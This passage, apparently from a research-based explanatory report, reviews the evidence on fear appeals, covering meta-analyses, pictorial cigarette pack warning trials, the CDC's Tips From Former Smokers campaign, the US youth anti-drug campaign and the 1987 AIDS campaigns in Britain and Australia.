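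The overall figure is not an independent confirmation of Tannenbaum's 0.29, since the two meta-analyses share most of their experiments. Bigsby and Albarracín's own search added only 15 comparisons. The result for self-efficacy is also less secure than it looks. Only one experiment in their collection varied self-efficacy information separately from response-efficacy information and measured intentions or behaviour. In that experiment, Sandy Wurtele and James Maddux (1987) tried to persuade women to exercise by stressing how susceptible they were to harm if they did not. Tannenbaum and colleagues calculated the effect of that warning for each version of the advice:

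| Advice included with the warning | Effect of stressing susceptibility (d) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.42 |
| The woman can do it | −0.11 |
| Exercise works | 0.75 |
| Both | 1.22 |

No theory of fear appeals predicts that a warning will work best with no advice and fail completely once women are told they can act on it. Each figure comes from only 40 women, so much of this pattern may be noise, and designing campaigns around it would be a mistake.

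Telling people that they are capable does not necessarily make them feel capable. Another meta-analysis, by Paschal Sheeran and colleagues (2014), grouped interventions by whether they had actually raised response efficacy and self-efficacy. Those that raised response efficacy alone had an effect of 0.38, while those that raised both had an effect of 0.98. Not all of the interventions were fear appeals, and each figure rests on only seven or eight results. But the gap suggests that self-efficacy matters and that the usual sentence of reassurance, such as "It's easy, anyone can do it", does little to increase it. Such a sentence helps people less than the map and timetable that the Yale students received.

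### The dispute over fear without efficacy

Researchers broadly agree that fear appeals work better on people who feel able to act, but disagree about their effect on everyone else. Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok, psychologists in the Netherlands, argue that frightening people who feel unable to act achieves nothing and may backfire. Dolores Albarracín, who worked on both the 2015 and the 2022 meta-analyses, and her colleagues argue that fear appeals still work on them, but less well.

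Part of the quarrel is about which experiments count. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. An experiment of this kind has four groups:

| | Low efficacy | High efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Low threat | Mild message, little confidence in the advice | Mild message, confidence in the advice |
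| High threat | Frightening message, little confidence in the advice | Frightening message, confidence in the advice |

This design lets researchers test whether the effect of threat depends on efficacy while holding the rest of the experiment constant. Only six studies qualified. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy did so only when threat was high (d = 0.71). Peters and colleagues concluded that nobody should use threatening messages unless a pilot study has shown that the intervention raises efficacy.

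Albarracín's side has much more evidence. Messages without an efficacy statement had a small but fairly certain benefit, averaging 0.21 across 154 samples, with an interval of 0.13 to 0.29. Tannenbaum and colleagues also looked for circumstances in which fear appeals made people worse off on average and found none. By contrast, a set of only six studies could easily miss a small effect of threat at low efficacy, so it can't show that there is no effect.

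The weakness of the larger analysis is that it compares different experiments. Those with an efficacy statement may also have had better-written messages, easier tasks or more willing participants, and Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are correlational. Some experiments that varied efficacy within a single study produced results much closer to what Peters and colleagues describe. In Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella's 2009 experiment on smokers, threatening messages had no effect on intentions when the efficacy message was weak (d = −0.01) and a large effect when it was strong (d = 0.81). That experiment measured intentions, so it could not have met Peters and colleagues' requirement that experiments measure behaviour.

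People can also feel confident that they can act on a warning that contains no efficacy statement. Most people who read a leaflet about tetanus already believe that vaccines work and know how to get one, so a frightening leaflet could persuade them without any reassurance. This would not show that fear helps people who feel helpless. Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018) returned to this argument in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, with smokers as the main case. According to Malouff's (2018) summary in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, they argued that no convincing experiment shows fear appeals working without high self-efficacy, and that smokers have little confidence that they can quit.

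The other main disagreement is about intentions. If fear changes only what people say they will do, as it did with the Yale students, an average that includes intentions will overstate its effect on behaviour. Peters and colleagues excluded intentions for this reason. According to Bigsby and Albarracín, the overall effect of fear appeals on behaviour in the 2013 analysis was 0.11 and not significant. The other side cites the average of 0.27 for behaviour in 70 samples, and Benjamin White and Albarracín replied to Kok's group in 2018 that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. But that average includes messages with efficacy statements, and comparison groups that saw nothing. It is evidence against the claim that fear appeals change only intentions, but it doesn't show whether fear works on people who doubt that they can act.

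The two sides' papers differ less on what to put in a message than their titles suggest. Bigsby and Albarracín separately analysed 19 comparisons from experiments that varied both fear and efficacy. Among people who saw the frightening message, encouraging efficacy information improved intentions and behaviour by d = 0.79, close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues found for behaviour. Both figures probably overstate what such information would add to a real campaign, because the comparison group in some of the experiments heard that the recommended action was difficult or did not work, which no campaign would tell its audience. Even so, both are more than twice the overall average for fear appeals, about 0.3 in each of the two large meta-analyses.

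By the end of the 2018 exchange, Kok's group and the commentators agreed that fear appeals have at best small effects on people with low efficacy, unless something else raises their efficacy. The evidence supports that position better than either of the stronger ones, because the six factorial studies cannot rule out a small benefit and the larger meta-analysis does not show that fear appeals are safe for everyone. An average effect near zero or slightly above it can include both people who responded well and people who turned away from the message.

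### One-off acts and lasting change

Fear appeals work better when they ask for something people need to do only once. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of d = 0.43 (an odds ratio of about 2.2) for one-off acts, such as getting vaccinated or signing up for a course, and 0.21 (about 1.5) for repeated behaviour, such as exercising or using a child seat on every journey. One plausible explanation is that repeated behaviour takes more effort, since a person can book an injection while still worried but has to go on exercising long after the worry has faded. The difference could also come from the topics, because no experimenter assigned some people to do something once and others to do the same thing repeatedly.

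A fraud warning can ask for a single act, such as "Agree on a family code word tonight", or for a habit, such as "Always check before you send money". The laboratory results suggest that fear may be more useful for the first kind of request, although the experiments were mainly about health and the family would still have to remember the code word when a call came.

The experiments provide little evidence about how long any effect lasts. Tannenbaum and colleagues could sort 244 samples by timing. Researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the message in 194 of them, between one day and two weeks later in 23, and after more than two weeks in only 27. Effects were no smaller in those 27 samples, but this is weak evidence against decay because the samples came from different experiments with different messages, and some of the groups were tiny. Messages that mentioned death had an average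 effect of 0.16 on the same day, 0.79 within two weeks and 0.35 after that. Messages that did not mention death averaged 0.34, 0.02 and 0.46. Mentioning death probably does not reverse the way persuasion changes over time. To measure decay, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or assign similar people at random to different delays.

### Wording that people resent

Newer meta-analyses of reactance show that the way a message gives its advice can cause resistance. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025; journal issue dated January 2026) combined 33 studies from 28 articles to compare language that leaves people little choice, such as "you must", with milder language. The forceful wording increased reactance (r = 0.20, or a d of about 0.4), anger (r = 0.21) and critical thoughts about the message (r = 0.17).

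People who felt angrier or had more critical thoughts were less persuaded, with correlations of −0.23 and −0.18. If anger caused the loss of persuasion, multiplying the two links would put its effect at 0.21 × −0.23, or about −0.05. That is equivalent to a d of −0.1, which is small but would cancel about a third of an average fear appeal's benefit. This estimate is rough because people who already disagree with a message may be the ones who get angry at it.

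Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, reached broadly similar conclusions about health messages from 35 results with 10,658 participants. The associations varied a good deal between studies, depending partly on the type of sample and participants' age and gender. A phrase that annoys students may therefore annoy pensioners less.

Neither meta-analysis tested whether frightening content causes reactance. The closest comparison in *Message effects on psychological reactance* was between messages about what people lose by ignoring advice and messages about what they gain by following it. Reactance was practically the same for both (r = −0.02), but that figure combines only 12 results, and a message about losses need not be frightening. The advice to avoid a commanding tone is better supported. For example, a bank can describe how a customer lost her savings and still write "you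 can hang up and call us back" instead of "you must never trust a caller".

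## Randomised trials of frightening pictures on cigarette packs

Most laboratory experiments on fear appeals show people a message once and question them the same day. Cigarette packs allow a longer and potentially cleaner test. Researchers can print the same sentence about lung cancer with or without a photograph of a diseased lung, and smokers then see the warning every time they take out a cigarette.

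*Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that randomly assigned 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina to pictorial or text-only warnings for four weeks. Each week the smokers brought in an eight-day supply of cigarettes, and staff stuck the assigned label on every pack. Participants smoked about nine cigarettes a day on average, so a typical participant had some 250 chances to see the label.

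By the end of the trial, 40% of smokers whose packs had pictures had tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% of those whose packs had only text. At the last visit, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for a week. For every 1,000 smokers, the pictures led to about 60 more attempts to quit and 19 more people with a smoke-free week. The estimate of 19 is much less certain, with a confidence interval of 1 to 37.

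The odds ratio for quit attempts was 1.29, which converts to a d of about 0.14. That is half the average effect on behaviour that Tannenbaum and colleagues found, but here the comparison group also saw a warning.

The two kinds of label in the trial differed in more than the picture. The pictorial labels covered the top half of the front and back of the pack, while the text-only labels went on the side, where American warnings already appear. The pictorial labels also carried newer statements than the Surgeon General's warnings on the text-only labels, which date from 1985. A large, newly worded label without a picture might have produced some of the extra attempts to quit.

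Taking part may also have encouraged people to quit. Before the trial, about 26% of each group reported an attempt in the previous month, so attempts rose by about eight percentage points even in the text group. Some of that rise could be because Brewer and colleagues asked about attempts more often during the trial. The smokers reported their own quitting, and those who guessed the study's purpose may have exaggerated.

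The researchers followed participants for only four weeks, which is too short to show whether anyone stopped for good. Someone who has gone seven days without a cigarette can easily start again. The trial also could not show whether the pictures would still prompt attempts to quit after a year, or whether they would discourage teenagers from starting.

### Attention, intention and quitting

Two meta-analyses show which outcomes pictorial warnings improve more than text alone. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) combined 37 experiments with 33,613 participants. *Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Some Risk Appraisals But Not Risk Beliefs* (Noar, Rohde and colleagues, 2020) updated the results for emotions and beliefs, using 57 samples with 42,854 participants. The table gives the effect of adding a picture to a text warning.

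| Outcome | Effect of pictures (d) | Number of results | Meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attracting attention | 0.79 | 6 | 2015 |
| Remembering the text | −0.03 | 5 | 2015 |
| Fear | 0.89 | 9 | 2020 |
| Thinking about the warning or the harms | 1.27 | 5 | 2020 |
| Believing that smoking is likely to cause harm | 0.03 | 16 | 2020 |
| Confidence in being able to quit | 0.01 | 2 | 2015 |
| Intention to quit | 0.54 | 8 | 2015 |

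The table has no row for quitting because only one experiment in the 2015 meta-analysis measured smoking behaviour. That experiment had 56 smokers and found no change, according to Brewer and colleagues. In nearly all the others, researchers questioned people immediately after showing them the labels, often on a computer screen. The four-week trial found a much smaller effect on quit attempts than the 0.54 for intention.

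Asking people which warning would work also exaggerates the benefit of pictures. When the same participants judged both kinds of label, pictures had an advantage of 1.37 in how strongly people thought the warning would motivate someone not to smoke. When separate groups each judged one kind, the advantage was 0.51. A government that tests its designs by showing smokers several versions side by side is likely to overestimate the benefit of pictures.

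### Trials since 2016

*Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) reports a three-month trial that found no effect on smoking. The researchers sold repackaged cigarettes to 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. One group received ordinary American packs, another received packs with Australian pictures of a gangrenous foot, a newborn baby and throat cancer, and the third received olive-coloured packs with no branding and only the usual text warning.

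The pictures made smokers think more often about quitting and enjoy their cigarettes less. Removing the branding alone had neither effect, so the pictures must have done more than hide the branding. But smoking fell by about two cigarettes a day in every group. Saliva tests for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, confirmed that the groups did not differ.

The San Diego result limits what the earlier trial can support but doesn't contradict it. Only 16 people in the San Diego trial had gone 30 days without smoking by the end. The odds ratio for pictures against ordinary packs was 1.1, with an interval from 0.32 to 3.79. The 1.53 that Brewer and colleagues found for a smoke-free week is well within that interval. Participants also got about half of their cigarettes outside the trial, in ordinary packs. Both trials could be right if pictures prompt attempts to quit mainly among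 smokers who already have some wish to.

Practical advice may help too. Lambert, Ferguson and colleagues (2024), in *Self-reported attention and responses to cigarette package labels*, gave 356 smokers a two-week supply of their usual brand with one of four kinds of labelling. All the packs carried the same warning sentences. One kind had only these sentences, and the others added large pictures, a leaflet on the benefits of quitting and how to do it, or both.

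Smokers who got only the pictures noticed and talked about the warnings more than the text-only group, but they were not clearly more likely to report forgoing a cigarette because of the labels (odds ratio 1.27, interval 0.63 to 2.56). Smokers who got both pictures and leaflets were more likely to report doing so (2.47, interval 1.28 to 4.79). This fits the theories in which fear needs a workable response, but the support is modest because the figures rely on what smokers remembered at the end of the trial, and the trial's main analysis found no extra benefit from combining the two. The pictorial labels were again larger and more prominent than the text.

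The newest trial, *Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors* (Goldstein, Jarman and colleagues, 2025), used picture and text warnings of the same size. The participants were 1,029 American adults who smoked small cigars. For three weeks, two groups received daily emailed surveys showing a mock pack, with pictorial warnings for one group and the existing text warnings for the other. A third group answered questions about their smoking without seeing any warning. The share of people who had tried to quit in the previous week rose more in the picture group than in the text group, ending at roughly four in ten against three in ten.

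However, quit attempts did not rise significantly more in the picture group than in the group that saw no warning. Attempts in that group also rose, from 16% to roughly three in ten, perhaps because frequent questions about smoking made people consider stopping. People who saw the pictures were more likely than either other group to report forgoing a cigar, a smaller step than trying to quit. Existing text warnings had no clear advantage over no warning on any of these measures. The pictorial labels also had new wording, and nobody smoked from the mock packs, so this trial doesn't isolate the effect of the picture on a real product either.

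*E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions*, from UNC Lineberger, a cancer centre at the University of North Carolina, reports a meta-analysis of text-only vaping warnings with 22,549 participants. The warnings raised intentions to quit, which suggests that text alone can have some effect on people who have not seen the warning many times before. Researchers at the same university also led the four-week trial, both pictorial meta-analyses and the cigar trial, so the favourable results are less independent than the number of papers suggests.

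### Fear, thinking and talking

According to Rogers's protection motivation theory, fear should change behaviour only by making people think a harm is worse or more likely. The pack experiments are hard to reconcile with this. Pictures frighten smokers a great deal but barely change how likely they think they are to fall ill, with a narrow interval of 0.00 to 0.07. The evidence on perceived severity is weaker, with an average effect of 0.16 from only three results. Perhaps the words on a pack already change these beliefs as much as a warning can, and the picture adds only emotion. Comparing picture warnings with text warnings can't rule this out.

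Pictures may instead work by keeping the subject on smokers' minds. In *Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts*, Brewer, Parada and colleagues (2019) reanalysed data from the four-week trial to look for the steps between seeing a picture and trying to quit. Attention, negative emotion, talking about the warning, and thinking about it and its subject all helped to explain the extra quit attempts, but changes in perceived risk did not.

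Conversations about the warnings were infrequent but more common among smokers with pictures on their packs, who reported 1.8 in the final week, compared with 1.2 for those with text. They also talked slightly more about quitting. A partner's or child's reaction to a picture could add pressure that lasts longer than the smoker's own shock.

This analysis can't show that fear or conversation caused the attempts to quit. The trial randomised who got a picture, but not who felt afraid or talked about it, and smokers who were already close to quitting may have done more of both. The trial also can't separate the effect of fear from that of other unpleasant feelings. On five-point scales, pictures raised fear by 0.63 points and negative emotions such as disgust by 0.64, so disgust may matter as much as fear.

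Unpleasantness alone does not seem to make a picture effective. In their 2020 meta-analysis, Noar and colleagues cite an experiment in which upsetting pictures unrelated to smoking were less effective than relevant ones, and evidence that mild pictures can be ineffective or counterproductive. *Cigarette Graphic Warning Labels Are Not Created Equal* (Evans, Peters and colleagues, 2017) concluded that graphic labels can raise or lower intentions to quit compared with text. An average advantage for pictures therefore does not mean that a particular picture will help.

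Smokers do try to avoid the pictures, as theories of fear control predict. But in the four-week trial by Brewer and colleagues, greater avoidance was associated with more quit attempts. In an earlier Canadian survey, described in the 2015 meta-analysis, smokers who avoided the warnings were just as likely as others to think about them or take steps towards quitting. One explanation is that smokers who cover a picture have to remember what is under the cover. Someone who changes the television channel during an advert can forget the subject more easily, so these results do not show that avoidance is harmless in other kinds of campaign.

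Pictures also cause more reactance than text, by about half a standard deviation in the 2015 meta-analysis. They still increased intentions to quit overall.

### Wear-out and changing the pictures

In *Trajectories of Responses to Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings*, Parada, Hall and colleagues (2018) tracked participants' reactions each week during the four-week trial and found that fear and other negative feelings declined. A pack-a-day smoker could see the same label about 7,300 times a year, so the reactions researchers measure at first sight must overstate how smokers react once a policy has been in place for years.

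Results from national surveys are more mixed. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a systematic review, describes a 2009 study by Ron Borland and colleagues that followed smokers in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Both pictorial and text-only warnings lost some of their effect over time, but Canada's pictorial warnings kept their effect better than Britain's then text-only warnings. A 2018 study by Dien Anshari and colleagues found that smokers in Canada and Mexico noticed pictorial warnings more over time, while negative feelings about the warnings rose in Australia and fell in Mexico. These studies measured reactions to warnings, and a smoker may notice a picture for years without trying to quit.

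In experiments outside the United States, pictures raised negative emotions by 0.97 in countries that did not yet require them and by 0.61 in countries that did. American participants, who also had no pictures on their packs, had the weakest reaction, at 0.48. Familiarity could explain the gap between the first two groups but not the weaker American reaction, so differences between the pictures or the participants must explain some of the variation.

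Governments use several pictures at once and replace the set from time to time so that smokers take longer to get used to them. Canada introduced the first pictorial warnings in 2001 and replaced them in 2012 and 2024, according to *Evaluating early implementation of the innovative Canadian policy of cigarette stick warnings* (2025). The reasoning is sound, but Canada's experience can't show how much new pictures help by themselves, because the government also enlarged the warnings from 50% to 75% of the front and back of the pack in 2012 and began to require warnings on individual cigarettes in 2024.

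Studies of whole populations have the same difficulty measuring smoking. Noar and colleagues cite reviews of 32 observational studies from 20 countries, in which stronger warnings were associated with more quit attempts and less smoking. Strong and colleagues cite an analysis of 60 countries that found no such association. Countries often raise tobacco taxes or restrict smoking in public around the time they change their packs, so it is hard to tell how much of any change in smoking is due to the pictures.

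### The American rule

More than 120 countries have adopted pictorial warnings, but the United States still does not require them. Congress ordered them in 2009, but in 2012 a federal appeals court rejected the first set, saying that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had "not provided a shred of evidence" that they reduce smoking. The FDA issued a new rule in 2020 with 11 warnings, which manufacturers would have to display in roughly equal numbers each year, according to the FDA's *Cigarette Labeling and Health Warning Requirements*.

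On 18 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit kept that rule on hold. According to the legal news site Regulatory Oversight (2026), the judges held that the FDA had probably exceeded its powers, because Congress had listed nine warnings and the agency required eleven. A federal court in Georgia had already struck down the rule in August 2025 because the FDA failed to disclose important data while drafting it, and that decision was on appeal to the Eleventh Circuit when the Fifth Circuit ruled. Both courts ruled on the FDA's powers and procedures, and neither rejected the evidence that pictures prompt smokers to try to quit.

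## Evaluations of national campaigns on smoking, drugs and HIV

Researchers can choose which warning each smoker sees on a cigarette pack, but a national television advertisement may reach almost everyone, leaving no unexposed group for comparison. Evaluators work around this in four main ways, each with its own bias.

| Method | What researchers compare | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated surveys | Behaviour before and after the campaign | Prices, laws and habits also change over time |
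| Exposure-response comparisons | People or areas with more and less exposure | Heavily exposed people may differ in other ways, such as how much television they watch |
| Helpline calls | Weeks with and without advertisements | Many callers never change their behaviour, and any advertisement that shows the number may bring calls |
| Random variation of dose | Areas that get extra advertising by lot and areas that don't | Viewers who have seen more advertisements may feel more pressure to say that they acted |

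Advertisers measure the dose in gross rating points, which are the percentage of the audience reached multiplied by the average number of times those people see the advertisement. If half the audience sees it twice, the dose is 100 points. A dose of 1,200 points averages 12 viewings per person, though some people see it far more often than others.

### Tips From Former Smokers

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched Tips From Former Smokers in 2012. Its advertisements show real people with severe illnesses caused by smoking. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Efforts to help smokers quit stall under Trump* (2026) describes one in which a woman says in a robotic voice that she wishes she had never seen a cigarette. Viewers then learn from a black screen that she died two days later. Most of the television advertisements end with the number of a free quitline, which offers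 counselling and, in many states, nicotine patches or gum. In Witte's terms, the viewer gets both a threat and a response that looks workable.

Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation*, used repeated surveys of 9,653 smokers from 2012 to 2018 to compare quit attempts across television markets and periods with different amounts of advertising. They estimated that 32.5% of smokers would try to quit in any three months without the campaign, and that an average advertising dose of 1,200 points raised that share by 3.9 percentage points. The odds ratio of 1.19 converts to a d of about 0.1, slightly below the 0.14 for quit attempts in the four-week trial of pictures on cigarette packs.

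The researchers measured the doses using television ratings, so the result doesn't depend on which advertisements smokers remembered. But markets where people watch more television receive larger doses, and their smokers may differ in ways the statistical controls missed.

A separate telephone survey gives some support. In *Evidence of the Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign*, Davis, Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues (2019) matched the answers of 357,180 smokers to the dose in their area. Among smokers with no exposure, 54.8% had tried to quit in the past year, compared with 56.1% in areas that received between 2,161 and 3,240 points. The figure was 59.3% in the highest-dose group, but that group contained only 1,062 people. These differences are small, and smokers may not accurately remember whether they tried to quit in the past year.

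Better evidence comes from the 2013 campaign, for which CDC varied the dose at random. *Does Digital Video Advertising Increase Population-Level Reach of Multimedia Campaigns?* reports that the planned national dose was about 800 points and that 67 randomly chosen markets were due to receive another 1,600. The draw excluded the 20 largest of the country's 210 markets because extra advertising there would have cost too much. After the campaign, 38.8% of smokers in the high-dose markets reported a recent quit attempt, compared with 34.9% elsewhere. Among African American smokers, the gap was much larger (50.9% versus 31.8%).

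The model that Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues used would predict a gap of roughly 2.4 points for that difference in dose, so the experiment gives no reason to think that they exaggerated the effect on quit attempts. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of fear, because no market received calm advertisements with the same quitline number.

### How CDC reached a million quits

Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues also estimated that the campaign led to just over one million lasting quits. They multiplied the 3.9-point increase by the number of adult smokers in each year and by the number of quarters in which the advertisements ran, which gave 16.4 million quit attempts. Surveys from four of the seven years suggested that 7.2% of people who tried to quit were still not smoking six months later. The researchers then deducted 15.3% for people who would relapse in the following year, using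 estimates from other studies:

$$16.4\text{ million} \times 0.072 \times (1 - 0.153) \approx 1.0\text{ million}$$

Smokers reported in the survey whether they had tried to quit at least once in the past three months, so someone whom the campaign prompted to try in three separate quarters counts three times towards the 16.4 million. CDC's *Tips Impact and Results* is therefore wrong to present the figure as the number of people who tried to quit.

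The paper also defines a lasting quit as at least six months in its abstract but at least one year in its results section. The estimate fits the longer definition because it deducts for relapse during the year after the first six months. Without that deduction, it would be about 1.18 million quits of at least six months.

More seriously, the researchers did not compare how many smokers stayed off cigarettes in areas with more and less advertising. They assumed that quit attempts prompted by the campaign succeeded as often as other attempts. Smokers prompted by an advertisement may have been less committed than others who tried to quit, or the advertisement may only have brought forward an attempt they were already planning. The quitline could, however, have helped more of the campaign's attempts succeed.

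The success rate is uncertain too. In *Evaluation of the National Tips From Former Smokers Campaign*, Neff, Patel and colleagues (2016) found a rate of 5.7% in 2014, with a confidence interval of 3.9% to 8.2%. Only 34% of the smokers in their first survey completed all four surveys, and people who had gone back to smoking may have been more likely to drop out. Using 5.7% for the whole period would reduce the million to about 794,000.

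*Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign on Population-Level Smoking Cessation* (Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues, 2018) used that 5.7% to estimate 522,000 lasting quits for 2012 to 2015. The 2020 paper's figures for the same four years add up to about 507,000. The similar totals are weak confirmation, because both calculations used much the same method and surveys from the same online panel.

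The published margin of error, from 877,000 to 1.11 million quits, is also too narrow. The odds ratio for quit attempts had a confidence interval of 1.11 to 1.27, which corresponds to an increase of about 2.3 to 5.4 percentage points. Carrying that range through the calculation gives 600,000 to 1.4 million quits, even if the 7.2% is exactly right. It is reasonable to conclude that the campaign led to several hundred thousand lasting quits, but the evidence is too weak to support a specific figure of one million.

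The campaign would be good value even if it led far fewer people to quit than officially estimated. CDC puts its cost at $3,800 for each early death prevented. If the true number of quits were half the official figure, and deaths prevented also fell by half, the cost would be about $7,600 per death prevented.

### What happened when the advertisements stopped

Calls to the national quitline rise quickly when the campaign's advertisements are on air and fall quickly when they stop. In *The Long-Term Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers® Campaign on Calls*, Mann and Murphy-Hoefer (2024) matched 8.6 million calls to advertising in each television market from 2012 to 2023. The quitline averaged 17,870 calls a week when the advertisements were on air and 10,674 when they were not. After adjusting for local smoking rates, the number of homes with a television and the long-term trend, they attributed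 almost 2.1 million extra calls to the campaign, an increase of 76% during the weeks on air.

Calls rose and fell with the advertisements year after year, so coincidence is unlikely to explain the pattern. However, the records count calls rather than callers, and many callers will not have quit. The advertisements' effect, at least on calls, also seems to have faded quickly, since calls fell whenever the advertising stopped.

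HealthDay (2025) reported in August that the CDC would stop airing the advertisements at the end of September, and The Philadelphia Inquirer later confirmed that they had gone off the air at about that time. An organisation that runs quitlines in 19 states received 25% fewer calls in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. Calls fell by about 45% in Texas, 25% in California and 18% in New York. They may have fallen less in California and New York partly because both states kept running some anti-smoking advertisements of their own.

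The effect of ending the campaign is hard to isolate because CDC had laid off the staff of its smoking office and withheld money from state tobacco programmes in 2025, so quitlines and the people who promote them had fewer resources at the same time. There are also no national figures, because the government dismissed the employee who compiled them. By July 2026, CDC had offered states $40 million to air old advertisements, compared with the usual $65 million, but it was unclear whether anyone would make new ones.

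It is too early to see any effect of the campaign's end on smoking itself. According to ABC News' *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026), 9% of American adults smoked in 2025, a record low. The campaign was still running for most of that year, and smoking had been falling for decades before it began. Even if fewer people quit because the campaign ended, smoking may keep falling, only more slowly.

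### The National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign

In the United States, the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign had much worse results. Congress gave it nearly $1 billion between 1998 and 2004, and broadcasters and publishers had to match each paid advertisement with free space or time of equal value. The campaign bought enough advertising for the average young person to see or hear about 2.5 of its youth advertisements a week.

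Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths*, followed a nationally representative panel through four rounds of interviews between 1999 and 2004. The first round included 8,117 young people aged 9 to 18, and the fourth 5,126. Interviewers visited them at home with a laptop, according to *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign* (Orwin, Cadell and colleagues, 2006). A recorded voice read the sensitive questions through headphones, and the young people answered by touching the screen. The laptop also played campaign advertisements so that researchers could find out which ones the young people remembered. In later rounds, it sometimes played one that had never been broadcast, as a check for false memories.

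The share of young people who remembered seeing the campaign's television advertisements at least once a week rose from 37% in 2000 to 74% in 2004. But most of the analyses by Hornik and colleagues found no effect on marijuana use or on attitudes to it.

Some results were unfavourable. Among young people who had not used marijuana, those with more exposure in one round had weaker intentions to avoid it in the next and thought others disapproved of it less. The associations were −0.07 and −0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. Exposure in the third round also predicted starting marijuana by the fourth (association 0.11, confidence interval 0.00 to 0.22).

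Constant warnings may have made teenagers think marijuana was common, since those with more exposure also tended to believe later that more of their peers used it. But the evidence that the campaign did harm is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. Teenagers who see or remember more advertisements may have been more likely to try marijuana anyway, and the evaluators ran so many tests that some would give unfavourable results by chance. The confidence interval for starting marijuana also barely excludes no effect.

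Marijuana use in the past month appeared to rise between 2000 and 2002 and then fall by 2004. An evaluator who compared only 2002 with 2004 could have credited the campaign with the fall, but Orwin and colleagues found no evidence that the campaign caused it. They did find signs that the campaign persuaded parents to talk to their children about drugs and do more fun activities with them, but this had little apparent effect on the children's beliefs or behaviour.

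Many of the advertisements were not fear appeals. Some taught teenagers how to refuse drugs, and others, under the slogan "What's Your Anti-Drug?", promoted hobbies or showed that most young people don't use drugs. Orwin and colleagues calculated how much of the television and radio advertising aimed at young people dealt with the negative consequences of drugs:

| Period | Share about negative consequences |
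|---|---|
| First half of 2001 | 0% |
| Second half of 2001 | 60% |
| First half of 2002 | 63% |
| Second half of 2002 to end of 2003 | 99–100% |
| First half of 2004 | 46% |

Even these advertisements were not necessarily frightening. The evaluators sorted them by theme rather than by how much they frightened viewers, and this category covered damage to physical and mental health, poor results at school and claims that drug money funds terrorism. A teenager may find a warning about bad grades unpleasant without being afraid.

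The campaign turned to warnings about consequences partly because of its early failures. In October 2002, the organisers put all their youth advertising into strong messages about the harms of marijuana and raised the target age from 11–14 to 14–16. The new advertisements did no better, and the only sign that exposure led teenagers to start using marijuana comes from this period. However, the unfavourable results on teenagers' views of their peers appeared through most of the campaign, including periods when few advertisements were about harm, so fear is unlikely to explain all of the disappointing results. Montana's later methamphetamine advertisements were far more gruesome and are a better test of whether frightening teenagers works.

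Tips and the drug campaign also called for different behaviour from their audiences. Tips addressed people who already smoked and gave them a helpline number to ring straight away. Most of the teenagers had never used marijuana and only had to keep not using it, so many of them had no behaviour to improve. The results are consistent with the idea that a helpline makes frightening messages effective, but they do not prove it.

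### The Grim Reaper and "Don't Die of Ignorance"

Britain and Australia both ran frightening campaigns about AIDS in 1987. In the British television advertisement, a volcano erupts and a chisel carves the word "AIDS" into a tombstone, while the actor John Hurt warns of a deadly disease with no known cure. The government also sent every household a leaflet titled *Don't Die of Ignorance*, which explained in plain language how the virus spreads and how to avoid it. Any effect of the campaign could have come from the leaflet as much as from the advertisement.

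Australia's Grim Reaper film had an immediate effect on testing. Morlet, Guinan and colleagues (1988) found that demand surged at an AIDS clinic and telephone hotline in Sydney during the campaign. Much of it came from people at low risk, and the clinic did not find a matching increase in infections. Beck, Donegan and colleagues (1987) described a similar rush at a London clinic after the British campaign. The campaigns clearly frightened people, but many of the low-risk people who responded took up appointments that people at higher risk may have needed.

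It is much less certain that either campaign changed sexual behaviour. Epidemiologists estimate that new HIV infections in Australia peaked around 1984, so the steepest improvement began before the Reaper appeared. In England, Nicoll, Hughes and colleagues (2001) found that sexually transmitted infections fell around the time of the government's campaign. But HIV transmission among gay men had already dropped in the early to mid-1980s, when gay organisations were spreading their own advice. The national campaign may have strengthened that change or extended it to heterosexual people, but it ran in every region, so we can't tell from the figures how much it added.

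Ron Penny, an immunologist on the committee behind the film, later said that some viewers had identified the Reaper with gay men or people with HIV, which its makers had not intended. The film was designed to show that everyone was at risk, but it may have made some viewers more afraid of the people already suffering most. The evidence for this is mainly testimony, and prejudice against gay men was strong before the film, so nobody can say how much the film added. Defenders reply that alarming the general public helped to create support for spending on AIDS and for practical measures such as clean needles for drug users, which is plausible but equally hard to measure.

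Experiments and smaller programmes give more direct evidence about fear and condom use. Allison Earl and Dolores Albarracín (2007) combined results from 150 groups that had received HIV-prevention programmes and 34 control groups. Programmes that used frightening arguments increased perceived risk immediately afterwards, but knowledge and condom use declined. After HIV counselling and testing, perceived risk fell while knowledge and condom use rose, both immediately and at a later follow-up.

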